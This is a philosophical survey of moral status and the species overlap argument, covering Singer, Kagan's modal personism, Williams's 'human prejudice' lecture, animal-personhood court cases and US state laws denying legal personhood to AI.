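Peter Singer accepts much of the argument and uses it mainly on behalf of animals. In *Animal Liberation* he asked whether scientists who experiment on animals would do the same experiment on a human with irreversible brain damage who was no more aware or self-directed than the animal. If not, he thought, they show a bias towards their own species. He wanted fewer experiments on animals and was not calling for more on humans. But he also held that killing a newborn is not, in itself, as serious as killing a person, and that parents may sometimes be justified in ending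 the life of a severely disabled baby.

McMahan reached a similar position in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He thinks the strong right not to be killed depends on a being's actual psychological capacities. He concludes that animals have a higher status than we usually suppose, and that the most severely cognitively impaired humans have a lower one.

Revisionists can soften these conclusions by pointing to other reasons for protecting infants and disabled people. Killing a baby would devastate her parents, or deprive a couple who want to adopt. If the law excluded some humans from protection, officials might draw the line in the wrong place. Any of us could suffer brain damage, so we all gain from a rule that protects people who have. But these are all reasons to protect infants and disabled people for the sake of others, not for their own. Most people think that killing an orphaned baby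 on a remote island would be just as wrong, even if nobody knew about her and nobody would adopt her, and that the wrong would be done to her.

The American philosopher Eva Kittay has a daughter, Sesha, with severe cognitive disabilities. In *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (2005), she objected that philosophers who compare people like Sesha with dogs or pigs often know very little about them. Sesha loves music and is deeply attached to the people close to her, but a list of the tests she would fail omits this. Kittay also rejected the idea that moral status depends on what an individual can do. She argued that being someone's child is enough, because treating a disabled woman as less than a person also denies the worth of her mother's care.

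The complaint about ignorance is fair, and it should make anyone hesitate before declaring that a particular person lacks a capacity. But it doesn't answer the argument, which requires only that some humans lack the relevant capacities. The appeal to parenthood has a different problem. A mother's tie to her daughter gives a special reason only to the mother, while status must give a reason to everyone. Kittay could reply that strangers can also recognise the daughter as somebody's child. But alien children and young chimpanzees have parents too. If the reply works, it protects alien children as well as human ones, and we still need to know why it doesn't protect the chimpanzees.

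### What an infant could become

The most obvious difference between a baby and a dog is that the baby will probably become a person. If the potential to develop self-awareness and reason is enough for full status, the baby qualifies and the dog doesn't. An alien baby with the same potential would qualify too.

One objection to basing a baby's rights on its potential is that having the potential to acquire a right is different from having the right. A potential president of the United States cannot command its armed forces, and a child who will one day have the right to vote doesn't have it now. Defenders answer that potential often does affect how we should treat someone. We give extra lessons to a child who could become a fine musician, and we would wrong children if we did nothing to prepare them for adult life. These examples show that potential can matter, but not that it matters enough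 to give a baby the same protection against killing as an adult.

In the 1972 paper that tied the right to life to the concept of a continuing self, Tooley used an imaginary drug to argue that the potential to become a person doesn't give a being a right to life. A kitten injected with the drug would grow up to be a person. Tooley thought it would not be seriously wrong to leave an ordinary kitten uninjected. He also thought it no worse to stop a process before it has produced a person than to decline to start it. So if someone injected a kitten by accident, it would not be seriously wrong to give it an antidote, or even kill it, before the drug took effect. The injected kitten has the same potential as a human baby, so if that potential doesn't give the kitten a right to life, it doesn't give the baby one either.

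Many people would reject the claim that stopping a process is no worse than failing to start it. We usually think it is worse to take away someone's food than not to offer them any. But they may still find it hard to believe that an accidental injection makes killing a kitten equivalent to murder.

Appealing to potential also protects a different set of beings than the commonsense view does. It seems to give full status to an early embryo, though many people doubt that an embryo has it. It doesn't protect the woman who will never become a person, or a baby who will die of a disease within weeks.

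### The norm of the species

On another approach, moral status depends on what kind of being someone is. Carl Cohen, who defended animal experiments in 1986, argued that humans who cannot make moral claims still have rights because they belong to a kind of being that can. John Finnis reached a similar conclusion from natural law, a tradition that bases morality on human nature. On these views, the baby and the disabled woman both have full status because humans are by nature rational.

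The better version of this view gives full status to all members of any rational species, including infants and the severely disabled. A cruder version gives it only to members of the human species. Suppose that a rational Martian species also has some severely disabled members. A disabled Martian and a disabled human with the same capacities each belong to a species whose members are typically rational, so it would be arbitrary to give full status only to the human.

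The superchimp is a harder case, because chimpanzees do not typically have minds like his. If only the norm of the species mattered, he would have the status of an ordinary chimpanzee. That is very hard to accept, so most defenders allow that either the norm of an individual's species or the individual's own capacities can be enough for full status.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two further puzzles about superchimps. If superchimps came to outnumber ordinary chimpanzees, the norm for the species would shift, and every ordinary chimpanzee would gain a higher status without having changed at all. If superchimps instead became a separate species, one might be born with a disability that left it with exactly the mind of an ordinary chimpanzee. It would have full status because of its species, while an ordinary chimpanzee with the same mind would not.

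Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, offers a human version. Suppose gene editing splits humanity into two groups that can no longer interbreed. By an extraordinary coincidence, everyone in the first group's next generation inherits a severe cognitive disability, while only a few members of the second group have it. If moral status depends on what is typical of a species, the disabled people in the first group have a lower status than equally disabled people in the second. Lloyd finds this implausible, and that seems right.

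A follower of Finnis can reply that a species' nature does not depend on what most of its members are like. Humans have two legs by nature, and this would remain true if a disaster left most of us with one. This reasonably answers the puzzles about numbers, but it does not explain why a nature should matter morally in someone who can never express it. Membership of a species depends on things like ancestry and the ability to interbreed, which nobody thinks important in themselves. Humanity seems important because humans can reason and care, and the disabled woman belongs to the species whether or not she can reason. Kieran Setiya, who defends a special concern among humans, also rejects the appeal to species norms.

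Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, turns this doubt into a general principle. He argues that we should give equal weight to the equal interests of beings whose only differences are merely biological. A property is merely biological, in his sense, if a being has it because it has a body and it entails nothing about the being's mind. Skin colour and sex are examples. Being human is another, since some humans have minds no more complex than those of other animals. Jaquet takes an illustration from the philosopher James Rachels, who discussed Eando Binder's story *The Teacher from Mars*. Like the alien in the fire, the teacher has a mind just like a human's, but his students on Earth abuse him because his body is of a different kind.

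Parenthood is the obvious counterexample, since parents may favour their own children and being someone's parent looks like a biological relation. Jaquet answers that only the social relation matters. A couple with one adopted child and one biological child would be wrong to care less about the adopted child's interests because of her genes. The principle is persuasive for the Martian teacher but less decisive for the disabled woman, because someone might think she differs from a chimpanzee in more than biology. She has missed out on the life of a person, and perhaps the chimpanzee hasn't.

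### Genes and half-formed capacities

To avoid relying on either potential or species, Liao (2008) proposes in *The Basis of Human Moral Status* that a being holds rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, roughly the genes that would direct the growth of a mind capable of acting on moral reasons. This differs from potential because a child who loses part of her brain to an injury in the womb may have no chance of becoming a moral agent, but she still has the genes. The theory also isn't speciesist in principle, because any creature with such genes would qualify. Liao adds that the basis need not be genetic, so a machine with something that did the same job would count too.

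The philosopher Christopher Grau objected that the theory leaves out some humans, presumably those whose disability comes from the genes themselves, and includes things that do not seem to deserve rights. He also argued that genes for moral agency are valuable only as a means to agency. Similarly, a recipe is worth keeping because someone might cook from it, and it is hard to see why one that nobody could ever use would be valuable in itself. Liao (2012), in *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*, argues that these objections do not undermine his account. But the last one looks serious because it applies to the very people the theory is supposed to help, those whose genes for moral agency will never produce it.

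Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum proposed in 2014 that we should look more closely at what babies and disabled people already do. Someone learning the piano who presses the keys slowly, one by one, isn't yet playing a piece, but this is an incomplete form of playing because it is part of learning to play. Similarly, when a baby takes turns smiling with her father, who is raising her to be a reasoning adult, she takes part in an incomplete form of following a rule. Many people who will never reason fully can do the same with those who care for them. Jaworska and Tannenbaum argue that a dog cannot, because it can flourish completely without reasoning and its owner has no grounds for trying to raise it to reason.

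An advantage of this account is that it relies on something the individual can actually do. It gives everyone, not just her father, a reason to respect the baby. But Jaworska and Tannenbaum claim only that such capacities raise someone's status above a dog's, and leave open whether they raise it to full moral status. The account also depends heavily on the claim that reasoning is part of human flourishing but not of a dog's. This is a claim about what is good for members of a species, so the account still relies on a species norm, though less prominently.

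### Kagan's modal personism

Shelly Kagan had long found Singer's charge of speciesism compelling. In 2015 he explained why he had begun to doubt it. Singer relied on the principle that we should give equal consideration to like interests. According to Kagan (2015), in *What’s Wrong with Speciesism*, this fails to show that speciesism is a mere prejudice. As Jaquet reconstructs the objection, it all depends on what "like" means:

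- If two interests are alike when they matter equally to the well-being of those who have them, the principle is open to doubt. Two prisoners may be equally miserable, but if one is innocent and the other committed a terrible crime, we may think that the innocent prisoner's misery matters more.
- If two interests are alike only when they are the same in every morally relevant way, the principle is safe. But it no longer counts against speciesists, who think that species is morally relevant.

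Singer replied that we can justify punishment by its effects, such as deterring crime, without giving the guilty person's interests less weight. Jaquet thinks this misses the point, because Kagan claims that deserved suffering matters less, whether or not punishment is useful. He sides with Kagan here but thinks his own argument about biology still shows that speciesism is wrong.

Kagan also doubted that most people are speciesists, arguing that nobody thinks Superman matters less because he comes from Krypton. He suggested that most of us instead accept *modal personism*, the view that a being who could have been a person has a higher status than a similar being who could not. A man whose brain was damaged in infancy might now have the mind of a dog. On this view, his interests still count for more than the dog's because he, unlike the dog, could have been a person. Surveys offer some evidence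 on whether most people think this way.

In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), Kagan developed the view in three ways. He counted potential as well as lost possibilities. He made both a matter of degree, so that someone who would have been a person but for one small accident has a stronger claim than someone for whom personhood was a remote possibility. And he held that such possibilities can raise a being's status only if its actual capacities already give it some status.

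These changes answer several objections to his first version. McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, pointed out that the original definition covered only those who could no longer become persons. It therefore gave extra status to a baby born without the higher parts of the brain, but not to a healthy baby. Counting potential removes this absurdity. DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, compared two babies who can never be conscious, one because of an accident in the womb and the other because of genes without which he would not have existed. Only the first could have been a person, and DeGrazia found it hard to believe that this gives him a higher status. Kagan can now agree, because the lost possibility of being a person can only raise a status the baby already has, and a baby with no capacity for consciousness may have none.

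Singer's complaint is also less damaging to Kagan's later view. Singer (2016), in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, describes Kagan as holding that someone's interests count more if the typical adults of her species are persons, a claim that natural law theorists have long made and critics have often answered. But Kagan's later view depends on what the individual could have been. The two views give different results in Lloyd's divided humanity. The disabled people in the first group belong to a species with no rational members in their generation, but they would have been persons without the unlucky mutations, so Kagan can give them the same status as disabled people in the second group.

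McMahan's other main objection rests on his view that each of us is essentially a mind, so that nothing incapable of consciousness could ever have been one of us. On this view, if a disability destroys the physical basis of personhood before consciousness begins, no conscious being has lost the chance to become a person. Since most severe cognitive disabilities arise that early, few people with them could have been persons, and Kagan's theory protects hardly anyone it was meant to protect. Kagan can reply that each of us is a human organism, which could have developed a different mind. McMahan calls his own account controversial, so this objection isn't decisive. But it would be strange if our duties to a disabled woman depended on how philosophers settle a dispute about identity.

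#### When dogs could be persons

A technology that could turn animals into persons is a harder problem for Kagan's view. McMahan and DeGrazia both imagine a genetic treatment that gradually gives a dog the mind of a person. DeGrazia argues that the dog and the resulting person would be the same individual, just as each of us is the same individual as the baby we once were. If such a treatment existed, every ordinary dog would be a being that could have been a person.

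Kagan answers that possibilities come in degrees. A dog today could become a person only if the world were very different, so this possibility adds almost nothing to its status. But Lloyd asks us to imagine a world where most puppies receive a treatment that makes them considerably more intelligent. One dog, Rover, misses it because of a mix-up at the vet's. On Kagan's view, Rover has a higher status than an otherwise identical dog in our world, and the status of every untreated dog rises as the treatment spreads from a few puppies to most. It is hard to see why treating other dogs should affect how much Rover's pain matters.

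The same feature makes the status of human beings depend on medical progress. If doctors found a way to prevent some severe disability, people who already had it would have come closer to being persons than anyone had thought possible, and their status would rise. We might well regret their disability more after such a discovery, but it seems wrong that their claim to our protection would have been weaker before it.

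#### Why should a lost possibility matter?

These cases are awkward partly because nobody has given a convincing reason to think that lost possibilities affect status. DeGrazia compares a lost possibility to a missed kick in American football. If the ball hits the post, the fans may regret it more than if it had gone wide, but the team still scores nothing. Similarly, we may regret that an accident prevented a man from becoming a person without thinking that he has a higher status because of it.

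Lloyd tries to supply the missing reason by appealing to luck, but he thinks this defence fails. The defence is that it seems unfair for someone to lose most of her moral status through an accident that was not her fault. In reply, he compares two poor children. The first child's parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before she was born, while the second child's family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich, but this doesn't give her a stronger claim to help. Both are badly off through no fault of their own, and how narrowly they missed a better life seems irrelevant.

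Kagan also thinks that the possibility of better capacities can raise someone's status, but that the possibility of worse ones doesn't lower it. Suppose a freak mutation gives a dog called Romulus the mind of an ordinary human. Kagan believes, surely rightly, that Romulus shouldn't lose status just because he could so easily have been a normal dog. But if that possibility shouldn't greatly reduce his status, we need to know why the possibility of better capacities may greatly increase a being's status.

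Others have been no more successful in defending modal personism. Roberts (2018), in *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism*, doubts that anyone will get beyond a bare appeal to intuition. Smolkin (2017), in *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism*, defends what he takes to be the best version of the view, but raises further problems that he thinks are harder to answer. Kagan was not confident that the view could be defended.

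The intuitions may not be reliable either. Jaquet argues that speciesism has shaped our beliefs about how much animals matter, so we shouldn't use those beliefs to support a theory that ranks humans above animals. Lloyd questions Kagan's view that curing a human's toothache is more important than curing an equally painful one in a mouse. A toothache also stops the human from working, reading or enjoying her friends, so she may simply have more to lose. Lloyd suggests imagining a human and a dog who each stub a toe, feel the same brief pain and immediately forget it. He thinks neither pain matters more. Kagan at first agreed, but later told Lloyd he was inclined to think the human's pain counts for more, though he felt this less strongly than in the toothache case.

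Lloyd proposes giving up ranks of status. If every being that can feel has the same status, the disabled woman has as much as anyone, and we don't need genes or lost possibilities to explain why. A human may still have more to lose than a dog by dying. But the dog then has the same status too, and most people who object to killing one human for her organs to save five would object much less to killing one rabbit to save five rabbits. Anyone who still thinks the two cases differ has to explain why, and then the overlap between species becomes a problem again.

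### What these views imply for other species

Each row below gives one view's verdicts on the four beings, using the most plausible version of that view. "Raised" means higher than for an animal with similar capacities.

| Source of status | Newborn baby | Woman who will never be a person | Superchimp | Rational alien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present capacities only | Lower | Lower | Full | Full |
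| Potential | Full | Lower | Full | Full |
| Norm of the species | Full | Full | Full, if his own capacities also count | Full |
| Genetic basis for moral agency | Full | Full, if she has the genes | Full, if he has an equivalent basis | Full |
| Modal personism | Raised | Raised, if she could have been a person | Full | Full |

The views differ on the baby and the disabled woman, but they all give the alien full status. Under each view, the alien's children and disabled relatives have the same status as ours. If a rescuer from a third species had to choose between a human baby and an alien baby, none of these views would give her a reason to prefer the human.

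People who defend the special standing of "all human beings" against Singer are therefore not necessarily defending a preference for humans over other intelligent beings. Many of them want to protect disabled people, and the theories they use would also protect disabled aliens, so anyone who wants to put humans ahead of aliens needs a different argument.

T. M. Scanlon may offer a different kind of argument. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he wrote that being "of human born" is a strong reason for us to give someone the same status as other humans, and he presented this as a matter of our relation to them. On this reading, the reason is agent-relative. It might justify loyalty to disabled humans, but like other appeals to fellowship, it cannot explain why a Martian should spare a human baby.

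### Chimpanzees and elephants in court

Courts have faced the species overlap argument when lawyers asked them to recognise animals as legal persons. A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights or duties of its own. Companies are legal persons although nobody thinks they have feelings, so the legal and moral questions are different. But judges who refuse to extend a right to an animal must give reasons, and these often resemble the theories above.

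In 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American organisation that seeks legal rights for animals, asked a New York court for a writ of habeas corpus on behalf of Tommy, a chimpanzee whose owner kept him in a cage. Such a writ requires someone holding a prisoner to justify the detention. An appeals court refused the request in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project v. Lavery* (2014), reasoning that rights go together with duties and that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or be held legally accountable for their actions.

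A baby cannot bear legal duties either. In a footnote, the judges accepted that some humans are less able than others to bear duties, but thought this made no difference because humans *collectively* have a unique ability to bear them.

This is an appeal to the norm of the species, and it has the same weakness. The claim that humans can collectively bear duties means that many humans can, and it is unclear why this should help a particular human who can't. One could also choose a larger group. Humans are primates, so some primates can bear legal duties, but nobody would infer that Tommy has rights because primates collectively can bear duties. Even if the group matters, we need to know why the species is the right group, a question Lloyd also raises about moral theories that rely on species.

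Four years later New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, declined to hear a further appeal about Tommy and another chimpanzee, Kiko. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with the outcome but criticised the lower court's reasoning. He noted that infants and comatose adults cannot bear duties, yet nobody thinks it improper to seek habeas corpus on their behalf. He thought the lower court's conclusion rested only on the fact that a chimpanzee is not human.

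The Court of Appeals considered the matter fully in the case of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. She was the one who passed the mirror test in a study published in 2006, by repeatedly touching a white cross that researchers had painted on her head. The Nonhuman Rights Project asked the court to move her to a sanctuary, and in 2022 the court refused by five votes to two.

Chief Judge Janet DiFiore, writing for the majority, did not dispute that elephants are intelligent and deserve proper care. She held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings, and repeated the point about duties, adding that animals cannot bear them individually or collectively. She also worried that if Happy could use the writ, courts might have to decide whether people could keep pets or use animals for work. The majority thought the legislature should make changes this large.

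The two dissenting judges looked at how earlier courts had used the writ. Judge Rowan Wilson described cases brought on behalf of enslaved people, married women and children when the law denied them many of the rights other people had. He thought the court should ask whether Happy's confinement was so harmful and unsuited to an elephant that she deserved relief. Judge Jenny Rivera argued that humans who lack full legal rights and responsibilities can already use the writ, so Happy's inability to bear duties was no reason to refuse it to her.

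The dissenters had the stronger argument about duties. If a two-year-old can have a right to liberty without any duties, a lack of duties cannot disqualify Happy from having that right. But that doesn't mean she should have won. The majority's concern about who should make such a large change in the law doesn't depend on any theory of moral status, and a judge could share it while believing that the zoo wronged her.

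The Nonhuman Rights Project asked the Colorado courts to release five elephants, Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo, from the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo in Colorado Springs. In January 2025, the state's Supreme Court unanimously held that Colorado's habeas corpus law applies only to persons and that an elephant is not one, however sophisticated its mental, emotional or social life. It added that the decision did not depend on the court's regard for the animals.

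The difference between the rulings would matter to a sophont. A superchimp could learn the rules, promise to keep them and answer for breaking them, so he might satisfy the test in *Lavery* as an individual. A group of rational aliens could certainly satisfy it. It is less clear that either would have a claim in Colorado, where the court interpreted the word "person" in a statute and did not ask what capacities a person must have, so they might need to persuade the legislature first.

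### Laws that deny personhood to AI

At least three American states have ruled out legal personhood for artificial intelligence. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, parts of the environment and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids government bodies to recognise personhood in AI, animals, plants, land, bodies of water, the weather and astronomical objects, among other things.

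These laws exclude AI as a category, whatever a particular system can do. Unlike the judges in *Lavery*, the legislators did not set a test that a machine could in principle pass. Their approach is understandable if the laws are meant for present systems, which few people regard as persons, and a legislature can repeal a law. But if someone built a machine that was self-aware, had feelings and could act on moral reasons, these states would deny it legal personhood because of the kind of thing it was.

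In 2025 legislators in Ohio and Missouri introduced bills that would go further by legally declaring AI systems non-sentient. The Ohio bill would also stop an AI system from marrying, owning property or managing a company. Both bills would hold the humans and companies behind a system responsible for the harm it causes. This is a good reason to refuse AI systems personhood, and it doesn't depend on their moral status. If an AI system were a legal person, its maker might try to avoid paying for damage by blaming the system, which might own nothing.

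The declaration about sentience is harder to defend. A legislature can decide who may own property, but not whether a machine feels anything. If a machine did feel something, the declaration would be false, and it might discourage courts from hearing the evidence. A state that wants to keep companies responsible for their machines can say so directly, just as it holds owners responsible for dog bites without denying that dogs have feelings.

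## Bernard Williams and the ethical meaning of being human

Since the theories that protect human infants also protect alien ones, a preference for humans needs another defence. The British philosopher Bernard Williams offered one in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture he gave at Princeton in 2002, published in a posthumous collection in 2006. He argued that "it's a human being" can be a good reason for one human to help another, and that it needs no further support, such as a feature that raises humans above other creatures. Critics call this outlook speciesism, and the title borrows the word "prejudice" from them. Williams preferred the term "humanism".

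### Important to us

Williams starts by rejecting the belief that human beings have some definite amount of importance in the universe. Petrarch and other Renaissance writers thought the amount was large because humans were so excellent. Luther thought humans were wretched, but that God cared intensely about their fallen state, which gave it absolute importance too. Bertrand Russell dwelt on how small the earth is and how briefly we live on it, as if this showed that we have almost no importance in the universe. Williams thinks Russell was as muddled as the others, because there is no cosmic point of view from which we could be either significant or insignificant.

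Things still matter, because human beings matter to human beings, and we are the ones making the judgements. When we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help without first asking how rational or self-aware they are. Critics often take such behaviour to imply that humans are more important than other animals in absolute terms. Williams replies that it need only imply that they are more important *to us*.

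The critics can still ask why "because she's human" justifies favouring someone when "because he's white" does not. Williams answers that few racists have actually treated race as a sufficient reason. They either discriminated without explaining themselves or, when they had to explain, claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral. Those claims were false, but they were at least the kind of claim that could be a relevant reason. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such support.

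We could try to justify favoring humans by pointing to language, culture and technology, but Williams doubts that this would help. He asks whether spraying insects to save our crops commits us to claiming that it is simply better for human culture to flourish than for insects to flourish. The diversity of insects is one of the most spectacular results of evolution, and "simply better" only makes sense from the cosmic point of view he has rejected.

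Williams uses the same reasoning against personists, who say that self-awareness and rationality are what make killing a human so serious. Personists have to explain why those properties matter morally when being human does not. They might answer that we value these properties and could not have any values without them. Williams accepts this, but replies that we also value human beings as such, so it gives us no ground for keeping one attitude and dropping the other. If personists say instead that the world is better for containing self-aware beings, they too are appealing to cosmic importance. Describing the lecture, Williams said that his opponents' mistake "involves an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe".

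The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* raise two good objections to this. First, we would probably do less about the fire if we learned that everyone inside was in a permanent vegetative state, so the properties of individuals do matter to us. Second, a critic of speciesism doesn't need the cosmic point of view any more than Williams does, because a person can judge from an entirely human standpoint that a pig's pain matters as much as her own.

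Williams could accept the second objection. In his defence, Grau (2016) points out in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that neither the personist nor the humanist would then have a deeper foundation. This helps the humanist, because a personist can't dismiss "it's a human being" merely for lacking further justification. But it doesn't make the two reasons equally good, since we can still compare our values and give some up, as Williams agrees. If we know that a creature is in agony, we know that something is going badly for it, which we can't tell just from knowing that it is human.

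### The impartial observer

Singer, as a utilitarian, would say that suffering matters whoever feels it. Utilitarians often explain this by imagining an ideal observer who knows about all the suffering in the world and takes it on equally. Our sympathies are strongest for those who are close to us or like us, and thinking about the observer is a way to correct that bias.

Williams doubts that such an observer could guide us. Much of the suffering the observer would see comes from animals eating one another, so it seems that we ought to consider policing nature, which Williams finds crazy. Utilitarians usually reply that we have better uses for our time, but to Williams this sounds like a rationalisation.

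He also thinks that nobody who uses the device has seriously imagined being the observer. Feeling every creature's suffering as vividly as one's own, even for a few seconds, would be unendurable, and anyone who acted on that experience would annihilate the planet if he could. Williams concludes that we cannot care equally about all suffering and stay sane, and that this is not a prejudice. He thinks we have good reason to extend our sympathy to other animals, but that doing so expresses a human disposition, for which English has the word "humane", rather than obedience to an authority outside human life.

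Singer replied in 2009 that this is an objection to *negative* utilitarianism, the view that we should minimise suffering but need not promote happiness, which he has never held. He argued that an observer who also felt the world's pleasures would want to destroy it only if he were extremely pessimistic. The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected in the same way in 2010. Grau answers that Williams chose the simplest version of the observer because he thought his point applied to every version. Grau argues that someone who felt all that pain would be in torment, and that the pleasures would be little consolation. He compares the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* where Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would build a happy world on the torture of one small child, and Alyosha says he would not.

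Grau is probably right about how the observer would feel, but this is only a weak objection to utilitarianism. A health minister choosing between treating migraine and treating arthritis tries to give every patient's pain equal weight, and she doesn't need to feel any of it. If she did, she would be in no state to decide. Grau himself says that an observer who had lost his sanity would have little authority over how we should live. But then the observer's wish to annihilate the planet has little authority either, and we can't treat it as the conclusion that impartial concern would lead to.

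### Aliens who know better

Williams holds that the universe has no point of view, but that there might one day be other creatures whose view of us we could respect. He ends his lecture by imagining several kinds. Aliens who come to destroy us, as in the film *Independence Day*, pose no ethical difficulty, since we would defend ourselves. He finds it harder to say what we should do about aliens who are kind and would like to live very closely with us, but are unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms.

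Williams's main case concerns aliens who are pleasant enough to look at, benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to instability, so they propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate on principle, while others would resist under the banner "Defend humanity".

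The resisters would be making an ethical appeal to loyalty to their species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to their people. "Basque" is not itself an ethical concept, but loyalty to one's people is. Williams thinks the main lesson of the story is that we already have the concept of loyalty to our species and use it whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. The only reason we seldom spell it out is that no other creature on earth could use the same idea about a different species.

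He then makes the case more extreme. Suppose the aliens, who are fair-minded and know our history well, conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Someone committed to judging by principles that any rational being could share might have to agree. If she hesitated, she couldn't be sure that her hesitation wasn't another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

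Singer answered that he would be on the side that does what is right. He thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could ever find that removing us was the only way to avoid much greater misery and injustice, but he said that if it really were, we should reject the instinct to stand by our own species. Savulescu held that self-interest could give us good reason to resist even if morality required us to give in. Grau objects, fairly it seems, that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether a believer in universal principles could justify resistance *morally* without appealing to humanity.

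But such a believer can often answer the challenge. Many personists are not utilitarians. A follower of Kant thinks it wrong to kill innocent persons to improve the world, and the billions of humans whom the aliens want to remove are persons. He would also object to aliens who altered our minds without our consent, however painlessly. A traveller from a third species, with no loyalty to humans, could condemn the aliens on the same grounds. So our feeling entitled to resist doesn't show that the entitlement comes from loyalty to our species.

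A better test of loyalty would have the aliens harm nobody and ask for our consent. Suppose they show us that we would live more peacefully if we gave up our languages, religions and festivals for theirs. Many people would refuse, and it would be odd to call them wicked. This partly supports Williams, since it suggests that attachment to what is ours can be a respectable motive. However, these people want to keep a way of life, and an alien raised by humans might want to keep it just as much.

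### Is the preference for humans like racism?

Williams's comparison with racism depends on how racists have usually justified themselves. Savulescu replies that this is an accident of history, because racists could treat race as a basic reason without making claims about intelligence, and humanists could offer bad rationalisations, such as that only humans have souls. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked, not how they must work. He adds that for many of us concern for humanity is at least as basic as any value we might use to justify it, whereas racists' justifications usually hid other motives.

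Williams conceded that the difference doesn't prove that humanism isn't a prejudice. A racist who openly favoured white people because they were white, and made no false claims about anyone, would be no better justified than other racists. So a humanist needs to say more in defence of his preference than that it is basic and that he is open about it.

Savulescu also disagrees with Williams about where reasons come from. He holds that some reasons don't depend on what we care about. In his view, the badness of someone's pain gives us a reason to relieve it, whether or not her pain bothers us. Williams had long argued that a person has a reason to do something only if he could conclude that he should do it by deliberating soundly from motives he already has. Savulescu objects that, on this view, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care about them.

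Grau thinks this is a caricature. The motives Williams had in mind include loyalties, projects and emotional dispositions as well as present desires, and deliberation can use the imagination and change what a person wants. An indifferent father may therefore have a reason to care about his daughter if he could reasonably come to do so. Grau's more important reply is that even if some reasons don't depend on what anyone cares about, one of them might be a reason for humans to care about humanity. Savulescu gives no argument to rule this out.

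This reply shows that humanism can survive either way, but it doesn't show that humanism is true. If Williams was right about reasons and humanists' loyalties give them reasons, a committed racist's loyalties would seem to give him reasons too. Racist loyalties often would not survive sound deliberation, because they depend on false beliefs. But the frank racist has no false beliefs of that sort, so the humanist would have to find some other fault in his loyalty and show that loyalty to humans doesn't share it.

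### Silicon neighbours

Savulescu repeatedly says that species is an arbitrary basis for concern. Belonging to the human species is just a matter of having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed with certain animals, and these facts have no moral significance in themselves. To bring this out, he imagines that half of the human population turns out to be made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't be greatly troubled, so species can't be what we care about. (Peter Carruthers had described a similar case in 1992.)

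Grau agrees that the discovery wouldn't matter much but draws a different conclusion. He follows Cora Diamond and Raimond Gaita, two philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein, in holding that "human being" is an everyday concept that is much older than genetics and already has ethical meaning. We apply it to those we recognise as sharing our kind of life. The silicon people would still count as human in this sense, whatever a biologist said about them. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau reads Patrone as agreeing that Williams was not using a simple biological concept.

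One of Williams's remarks fits this reading. A human embryo has human genes, but Williams thinks we needn't call it a human being, any more than we need to call a cow's embryo a cow. He recalls Jonathan Glover's remark that someone promised a chicken dinner could complain if served an omelette made from fertilised eggs. But Williams also says that "human being", in the view he is defending, means an animal of our species, a definition that fits the silicon people rather badly.

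The philosopher Sophie-Grace Chappell thinks that in the silicon case we would instead have learned that there is more than one species of person. Grau doubts that the choice between these descriptions matters much, but it matters a great deal for sophonts. If Chappell is right, we would find that half of our neighbours belong to another species and would go on treating them as equals, as personists recommend.

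If Grau is right, we need to know why the silicon people still count as human. Presumably they do because they grew up in our families, speak our languages, fall in love and fear death. But the husband whose hospital scan showed that he came from another planet might have shared human life just as fully for thirty years. If he counts as human too, the everyday concept isn't limited to our species, and humanism becomes a loyalty to those who share our life. That view is attractive, but it gives us no reason to exclude a sophont who lives among us.

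### Why we do not eat our dead

Diamond's best-known argument for the everyday concept, in *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978), starts from the fact that we don't eat human corpses, even when someone has died in an accident and the meat would be good. A corpse has no self-awareness and cannot suffer, so none of the capacities that personists list explains why we treat it differently from a dead pig. Diamond's explanation is that a human being is not something to eat. She thinks we learn this as part of learning what a human being is, along with giving people names and holding funerals for them, rather than inferring it from a principle about rights or interests. She was a vegetarian, and wanted people to see animals as fellow creatures too, not just as bundles of interests.

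Grau uses the example against Savulescu, who also appeals to our practices. Savulescu argues that because we sometimes disconnect the feeding tubes of patients in a permanent vegetative state, we value the characteristics of persons and not human life as such. Grau replies that withdrawing treatment from someone doesn't show that we place no value on her life. He adds that Savulescu ignores the many ways we respond to people simply as human beings, including how we treat them after death.

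McMahan admitted in 2005 that it is hard to justify treating human and animal bodies differently on the basis of what each individual is like. He asked whether this difficulty should make us doubt the practice or the theory. The question is reasonable, since people have felt just as strongly about indefensible customs. But few of us could seriously wonder whether refusing to eat our grandmother is a mistake, so a theory that cannot explain this refusal has probably left something out.

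Diamond is right that a list of capacities leaves something out, but it is less clear that the missing element is species. Many people would be horrified to eat the family dog, and we would be unlikely to eat an alien friend who had died in a car crash. Herodotus, on the other hand, describes a people who ate their dead parents and were appalled at the idea of burning them. What seems to matter in each case is what the dead individual was to the living, and non-humans can matter to us in this way too.

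### What loyalty cannot justify

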